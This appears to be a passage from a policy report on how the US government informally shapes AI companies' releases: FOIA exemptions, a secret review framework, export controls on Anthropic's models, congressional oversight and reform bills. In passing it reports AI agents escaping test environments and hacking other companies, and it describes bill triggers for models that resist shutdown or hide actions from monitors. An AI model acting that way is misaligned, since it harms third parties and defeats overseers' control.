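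It is also surprising because an official had told reporters on 3 August that the framework being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified it later. Government rules allow this even after somebody has requested the document, but only case by case and with a senior official involved. Or the seven pages may include a few secret details, such as the threshold. FOIA would then require the government to release whatever it can reasonably separate from those details, but the office maintained that it could separate nothing.

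The claim is even harder to reconcile with the 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, because officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email or to people without a security clearance. Some AI companies have cleared staff and secure systems, so the claim is possible, but the government has not publicly explained how it sent the messages.

**Exemption 3** applies when another statute requires or allows secrecy. The office relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn the government about attacks by keeping what they share confidential. But that protection covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as the address of a hostile server or a method of blocking it. A framework that the government wrote itself doesn't look like either of these, and neither does a list of customers. The Department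 of Justice, which lists the statutes that courts have accepted under this exemption, notes that courts have occasionally disagreed about whether a particular statute qualifies, but the dispute here is more likely to be about whether these records fit the statute.

**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside itself. The office said the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. This is one of its stronger claims, because businesses usually keep customer lists private, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision that has strongly supported withholding when the government also promised confidentiality. There is also a security argument, since a published list would show hackers which organisations have a powerful hacking tool worth stealing. But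 the exemption fits the names better than officials' decisions about them, because a decision to reject a customer would not have come from the company.

**Exemption 5** covers documents within or between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. The office invoked the protections for the president's communications, for discussion before a decision, and for a lawyer's advice to a client. All three fit the draft order of 24 May, which includes an exchange about legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law.

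The government has a weaker case for withholding the framework under Exemption 5. The protection for discussion before a decision applies to exchanges inside the government and generally ends when the government adopts a policy. Data Privacy and Security Insider relays a report that the cyber director's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat papers from outside groups as internal when those groups were pursuing their own interests. The three companies seem to be in that position, since they were editing rules for their own products. The government can reply that the protection for presidential communications extends to final documents. It might also argue that the text of 31 July was not final. Forlini (2026) describes the companies' meeting on 4 August as a review of "the current draft", although the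 White House had announced on 3 August that the framework was complete.

Harper writes in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* that requesters call Exemption 5 the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. They have reason to be suspicious, but the exemption also serves a purpose, because officials would write less down if they expected every draft to become public.

### What the index reveals despite the refusal

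The cyber director's office confirmed that the records exist, which agencies sometimes refuse to do. Its short descriptions of them contain some of the best public evidence about how the review works.

The index describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release, which confirms that the government helped choose who gets a model first. That fits Altman's memo to OpenAI staff about customer-by-customer approval better than it fits the White House's position that companies alone decide on releases. Companies apparently proposed their own customers, and officials then told them which ones they could supply.

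Officials began sending these messages on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. This was more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules. The messages continued until 17 September, about one every three days on average, so the practice outlasted the two disputes of June. The last date may only reflect when officials stopped searching. One of the 28 records is a letter from the Commerce Department, possibly Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June about Mythos 5, which came with a list of approved organisations. If so, the government is withholding a letter that reporters have already described.

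The draft order is the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It is dated between 21 May, when Trump cancelled the signing ceremony, and the final order of 2 June. The government apparently found no later legal memo about the framework itself. That may be because its lawyers think a voluntary scheme needs no statute, which is reasonable if companies can really refuse but much less so if refusing is risky. A narrow search could also have missed other advice.

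The index doesn't list any company or model. No judge appears to have ruled on the exemptions since October. If the dispute continues, the judge can read the 60 pages in private and order the government to release parts of them. Courts usually defer to officials on classification, so Protect Democracy's best prospect may be a partly redacted framework, or emails without the customers' names. Even these would show outsiders the length of the review, the officials in charge and how many organisations got each model early.

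### Company statements, leaks and lawsuits

FOIA covers only federal agencies, and even there it has gaps. Companies produce most of the other evidence, and they usually decide what to publish. They can be very open. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks, and two outside groups it had invited published their own analysis. The public learned much more about that failure than about the government's rules for preventing another. But a company that depends on officials has reasons to describe their requests gently, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-5.6.

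Leaked messages are often franker than announcements because they were written for colleagues. They are also accidental and partial. The leaker chooses which memo to release, and reporters may see only one message from a long exchange. Altman's memo records his understanding of what the government wanted, which may differ from what officials told him.

Lawsuits produce better evidence because courts can order both sides to hand over documents and require witnesses to testify under oath. Without Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, outsiders would probably not know of Emil Michael's risk memo, or of the email in which he told Dario Amodei that a deal was close. But somebody has to sue, and the case has to last long enough to produce evidence. Legion LegalTech dropped its challenge to the export controls before the government had answered, so the case produced a detailed complaint but no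 internal government documents. Judges can also seal evidence, and settlements usually stop more from being collected.

### Records of money

American agencies have to report most of their contracts to public databases such as USAspending.gov, which list the supplier, the amount, the dates and a short description. These records would show whether a company has a lot of government business to lose. They generally do not include the contract's text, so a reader cannot find a clause on surveillance or learn which safeguards the buyer asked the company to remove. If an agency buys a model through a cloud provider or another contractor, the developer's name may not appear.

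The Pentagon can buy a prototype through an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was one of these. Public spending data on such agreements is less complete, and classified purchases may not appear in it at all. CAISI's testing agreements do not belong in a spending database because the government is not buying anything.

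Publicly traded companies must disclose facts that would matter to investors. Through these disclosures, outsiders learned the terms of the government's stake in Intel and of the 15% payment that officials "expected" from Nvidia. The duty has two large gaps. It excludes facts too minor to affect an investor's decision, which may include a brief delay to one product, and it barely applies to private companies. Protect Democracy noted in September that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to list their shares. Their prospectuses would have to describe serious risks to the business, which could include dependence on officials' approval for new models.

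Senior American officials must file public reports of their investments, debts and outside positions, and report larger share trades within 45 days. These reports would reveal a financial reason to favour a company. In 2025, the White House issued ethics waivers that let David Sacks advise on AI and cryptocurrency while he still held investments in technology. But the forms don't record what officials do. Most part-time and lower-ranking advisers file confidential forms instead, so a case like Paul Christiano's, with one role in the Commerce Department and another at OpenAI, might never appear on a public form.

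### Records of contacts

Lobbying reports cover contacts that companies start. They leave out officials' requests to companies, which matter most for informal influence. Every quarter, a company or firm that employs lobbyists must disclose roughly how much it spent, which issues it raised and which agencies it contacted, but it doesn't have to name the officials or describe the conversations. The law also generally counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least 20% of their time working for a client on lobbying. A chief executive who phones the commerce secretary twice a month would fall far below that threshold.

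Secret Service visitor logs could show who came to the White House, when, and whom they were due to see. The Obama and Biden administrations voluntarily published most of their logs, but the Trump administration has not. In 2013 an appeals court held that requesters can't use FOIA to get logs of visits to the president's own staff, though they can still use it for visits to White House offices that count as agencies. The cyber director's office and the science office both answer FOIA requests, so a requester might obtain logs of their visitors. These logs would not show what an executive discussed during a visit, and they don't cover phone calls.

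American law requires much more when the government sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, an agency normally has to announce the committee's meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and balance the members' viewpoints. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created in a 2020 law, has worked this way. If the law applied to the companies that helped write the review framework, the public could read their edits.

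The law probably does not apply. Courts have read it narrowly, to cover groups with some formal structure that the government sets up or controls, but not officials who consult companies one at a time. The joint edits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a harder case because the three companies gave advice as a group. The government would answer that they only commented on a draft, and it would probably win unless someone could show that the companies met regularly at officials' request. Showing that would take the kind of records that the law would require if it applied.

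### What each channel leaves behind

| Channel | Record normally made | Can the public see it? | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Notice of appointment, board minutes | The notice, but not the minutes | OpenAI's 2024 announcement that Paul Nakasone had joined |
| Commitments | The promise, then the company's own policy | Yes, though not proof of compliance | The safety frameworks that METR lists |
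| Testing and classified work | Agreement, test results | Mostly no in the US, more often in Britain | The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Contracts | Award notice, contract, negotiating emails | The award usually, the rest rarely | The parts of its Pentagon contract that OpenAI published |
| Release reviews | Framework, messages about approved customers | No, only descriptions of them | The Vaughn index of 30 October 2026 |
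| Shareholdings | Share agreement, notice to investors | Yes for listed companies, seldom for private ones | Intel's 2025 filing on the government's stake |

Outsiders can usually find out that a relationship exists, but records of what officials asked for are much harder to get. Even when Britain publishes test results, the scores do not show what the government asked the developer to do about them.

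### Records withheld and records never made

The framework and the 28 messages exist, so a judge can order the government to release them, and a later administration can publish them voluntarily. The same is true of CAISI's unpublished assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes officials' instruction to stop publishing these assessments as part of a fight inside the White House over how much the public should see, so the instruction may eventually be reversed.

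Some records come out too late to be much use. The president's close advisers are outside FOIA while he is in office. Their records become open to requests five years after he leaves, and archivists then have to review them. In 2026, the National Archives was still clearing papers from Trump's first term, and it proposed to release one batch of 4,402 pages that October at the earliest, nearly six years after that term ended (NARA 2026). Under the five-year rule, any note a White House adviser made of the phone call in which Sacks turned Trump against the first draft of the AI order would not be open to requests until January 2034.

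Officials can also keep records where nobody searches for them. Techdirt describes a lawsuit in which a journalist and an advocacy group accuse the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission of hiding his use of Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Even when an agency says it has no records, some may exist. The State Department's inspector general told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that the office had no records of a report that journalists had already quoted.

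Gaps in the records are hard to interpret. Protect Democracy asked for the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to companies, and the index lists none. Officials may have explained the terms only orally, the search may have missed them, or there may be no terms.

A telephone call leaves no record of what was said unless somebody takes notes. Federal regulations require agencies to document important decisions and commitments that officials reach orally, including by telephone. But FOIA only gives access to existing records, so a requester cannot use it to make an official write a missing note. Protect Democracy's original request covered notes of telephone conversations about several matters, and it could not have produced any for calls where nobody took notes.

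The calls between officials and Anthropic on 12 June 2026 may have left little record. Lutnick's letter that afternoon recorded the order but not the conversation that led to it. Phone logs could show at most who called whom and for how long. The people on the calls already disagree about what was said, and if nobody took notes, their memories are the only evidence.

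## Oversight by Congress and proposals for reform

Congress can get past some of the obstacles that stop courts and FOIA requesters. A committee can question officials in public, and its demands for documents aren't subject to FOIA's exemptions. But the majority party controls subpoenas, and in 2026 the president's party had the majority in both chambers. As a result, lawmakers who wanted to know why the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models mostly had to ask by letter.

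### What lawmakers asked about the export controls

On 18 June, six days after Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, four members of Congress sent him twelve questions in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The signatories were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked for answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

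The nearest thing to a reply came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned him about the controls at a budget hearing. His testimony and Lutnick's later letters to Anthropic answer only a few of the twelve questions:

| What the four members asked | Official answer on the public record |
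|---|---|
| Did the department follow the interagency and public notice process? | There was no interagency review, and Kessler said the department didn't need one |
| Why did it think foreign military intelligence might get the models? | "Our evaluation of the risks", without details |
| Who tested the models, and what did they find? | Kessler pointed to CAISI, which has published no findings |
| Do models that remain available have the same abilities? | None |
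| Did officials first ask Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily? | None on the record, only conflicting anonymous accounts |
| What would end the controls, and who decides? | Lutnick ended them in return for three commitments, but gave no general criteria |
| Has any other developer received such a letter? | None |

The four members asked Kessler about the interagency process that they say the 2018 export law requires before the department treats a technology as "emerging" and controls it. That process includes public notice. Kessler instead explained that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences but don't have to approve is-informed letters. He does not seem to have addressed public notice.

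He also declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

Ami Bera, a Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order, which the order calls voluntary. Kessler may have had only dangerous models in mind, but no other official is known to have come so close to stating a penalty for staying out of the review. An executive who heard him would have good reason to think refusing was riskier than before.

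Both Democrats and Republicans on the committee raised complaints. Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which gave the committee some leverage.

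Several senators also wrote to the administration about the unpublished review framework, according to the Center for American Progress. No reply appears to be public either. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. They called for hearings but, being in the minority, could not hold any themselves. Their letters were a mild form of informal influence, since the companies had no legal duty to reply.

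### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will control congressional subpoenas from 3 January 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a list of the investigations lawmakers have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker of the House, has promised to investigate Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce".

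Jeffries was reacting to another case of informal influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The board said it did not intend to bring him back. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed its directors.

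No hearing since the November elections appears to have focused on the June controls or the review framework. On 2 December a House subcommittee discussed cyberattacks that use AI, and its members suggested that existing law might be enough, as White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing on export controls, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, for the next day, with Huang as the only listed witness.

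Congress can obtain agency records when a committee chair wants them. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May. A committee could seek CAISI's test results for Fable 5 in the same way, but it is unclear which one would, because several have jurisdiction over AI. Jeffries has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction.

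### Disclosing what officials ask for

The quickest reform would be for the president to publish the review framework, which he can do at any time without a new law. In September, a left-right coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked him to do so. The coalition argues that secrecy favours the largest developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. When officials went through the framework with the industry, they generally left out smaller and open-source companies.

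This argument is strongest for a company about to build its first frontier model, because it has to plan for a review of unknown length and cannot realistically ask a competitor for the text. The argument is weaker for open-source developers as long as the framework exempts open models.

The *JAWBONE Act*, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in June 2026, would require every federal agency to report what its officials say to broadcasters, online platforms and AI companies about the expression these companies carry or produce. Agencies would report at least every 120 days to the White House science office, which would publish a searchable summary of each contact and identify any request in it, "whether implied or express". The office could black out whatever FOIA exempts, but it would have to name the exemption. Senior members of two congressional committees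 would get the full records. Inspectors general would check every two years that agencies were reporting properly.

The bill would also make it illegal for officials to coerce these companies into a "content action". For an AI company, that means changing what its system tells people or limiting who can interact with it. Anyone harmed could sue for compensation, which is almost impossible against federal officials today. A judge could allow up to 60 days of evidence-gathering before deciding whether to dismiss the case. This would help plaintiffs like those in *Murthy*, who could not prove what had caused their losses. The government would generally pay any damages, unless the official had acted wilfully and wantonly.

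The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 16 September by 18 votes to 10, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to remove AI companies from the bill and lost by 15 votes to 13. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She said the employee could face a lawsuit because no federal AI law backs the request. Her example overstates the problem, since the bill forbids coercion but allows requests, and nuclear secrecy law already covers much of what the employee would worry about. But the bill counts implying even "the possibility" of unfavourable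 action as coercion, so a cautious official might say nothing about a danger in a field such as biology, which has no such secrecy law.

If officials stopped contacting companies for fear of being sued, small companies would be hurt most. a16z, which supports the bill, points out that startups have the fewest contacts with government and may benefit most from officials' warnings. The bill tries to protect useful contact by requiring judges to consider whether the official said that the message had no legal force and whether it contained facts the company could use. Those provisions would help officials win lawsuits, but they may not persuade worried officials to contact companies in the first place.

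Disclosure could also reveal weaknesses in a model before its developer had fixed them. The bill excludes classified information, and a 120-day reporting cycle would often give the developer time to fix them first. Security researchers already wait for a fix before publishing, and the same practice would suit most official warnings.

The bill has gaps that matter more for AI. It covers only what officials tell companies, so a call like the one Jassy reportedly made to officials would stay out of the database. A request to delay a launch may not count as being about expression, which would leave it out too. The science office would run the database, so it would decide how to summarise its own requests. It was one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

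### A temporary power to restrict a model

Several proposals would replace improvised restrictions with a power that Congress defines. Anthropic has supported the idea since June, and on 1 December its chief executive again asked the government to regulate all frontier AI companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside the company as chilly.

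The most detailed version is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others, including Franklin. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to expect that the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

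The secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any repair that would satisfy the department. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, but the secretary could renew it any number of times with new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

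Congress would receive each order within three days. The public would see final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order itself. Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

Representative Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the homeland security secretary a similar power, but only after something has gone wrong. The triggers include a model that resists being shut down, hides its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit. It would also have to tell its users about the order as far as practicable, so the public would probably hear of it quickly. The bill would exempt from FOIA any unpublished information the company gave the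 government.

Adam Conner's proposal at the Center for American Progress is less detailed but broader. He wants disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override such a restriction.

One objection is that a statute could entrench licensing. Officials with a lawful emergency power might use it whenever they were nervous, and a company might accept permanent conditions to get an order lifted, as Anthropic accepted commitments in June. This worry is reasonable because officials could keep renewing an order every 90 days. However, Lutnick needed no new statute to take Fable 5 offline, and he set no time limit. A power with deadlines and a duty to explain would be an improvement if it replaced the existing one, but officials who kept both could use whichever suited them.

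The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent that. It would be the only way any official, "including the President", could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither House bill has advanced far. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one sponsor wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to committee on 23 July as its first action, and no vote appears to have followed.

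### Safety frameworks that outsiders audit

Another approach relies less on officials' judgement by having independent experts check the companies. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, proposed in 2025 that private bodies licensed by the government should certify AI developers that volunteered. In return, the developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

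The FRONTIER Act would make a version of this compulsory. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, and publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

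According to the think tank FAI, an auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while a verifier also judges whether its precautions are good enough. Verification would address a weakness of California's SB 53, which lets each company set its own framework. The fines are also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that broke its framework to avoid a $20 million delay could owe that much in fines after 20 days.

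But the verifiers' reports to the government would be exempt from FOIA, and the companies would pay the verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest and have Congress's audit office report each year on the verifiers' independence. It would also block states from imposing similar duties on AI developers, so California could no longer enforce much of SB 53, even if the federal system proved weak.

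### Safeguards borrowed from censorship law

American courts are most suspicious of licences that people need in order to speak. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, because the government stops the speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, then go to court and prove their case, and it required the judge to rule promptly. In a 1971 case about customs officers seizing obscene pictures, it gave officials 14 days to start court proceedings.

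It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights but probably does protect text that people use a model to write. It discusses the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence to publish an encryption program. A district court ruled in his favour. An appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, and the case is not binding precedent.

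Vagle argues that any licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unsettled whether the Constitution requires them. This seems sensible, since a deadline and review by a judge are useful either way. Mark and Scher support requiring government approval for new models and expect courts to accept it with proper safeguards, but they believe officials would need new authority from Congress. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

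### The June directive under each proposal

Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, partly relaxed the controls on 26 June and withdrew them on 30 June. Had each proposal been law by then, the public would have seen very different amounts:

| Proposal | What someone would have published | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| JAWBONE Act | Probably nothing, or else a summary of the calls and the letter | White House science office, from agency reports due by 10 October |
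| FRONTIER Act, emergency power | Reasons for lifting the order, in part and then in full | Commerce Department, after 26 and 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, because none of its triggers had occurred | Nobody |
| Conner's proposal | The restriction itself | The administration, by a deadline Congress would have to choose |
| FRONTIER Act, audits | A report on Fable 5's risks, then a redacted audit | Anthropic, by the launch on 9 June, then yearly |
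| *Freedman* safeguards | A court filing and a ruling, perhaps redacted | Commerce Department by 26 June, then the judge |

The JAWBONE Act would probably not have covered the directive, because it exempts the lawful enforcement of federal law and Lutnick was using an export statute. It might have covered the request to OpenAI two weeks later, which did not rely on such a law, if a judge agreed that limiting the first customers was a content action.

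Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received a description of the danger on the first day. Lutnick's letter did not include one. Four congressional committees would have had the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June, three days before the four members wrote to ask for much the same information. A licensed verifier could also have given an outside opinion on the Amazon report. But Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, would have been worse off, because the controls ended before any final order was likely, so no court could have heard its claim that the department had exceeded its powers.

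All this assumes that Lutnick would have used the new power. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, he would have struggled to show an imminent catastrophic risk. But he could still have sent the export letter. The FRONTIER Act bars officials from using other powers only when they are acting against such a risk, and he had justified the letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Conner's proposal would have covered the letter whatever reason Lutnick gave.
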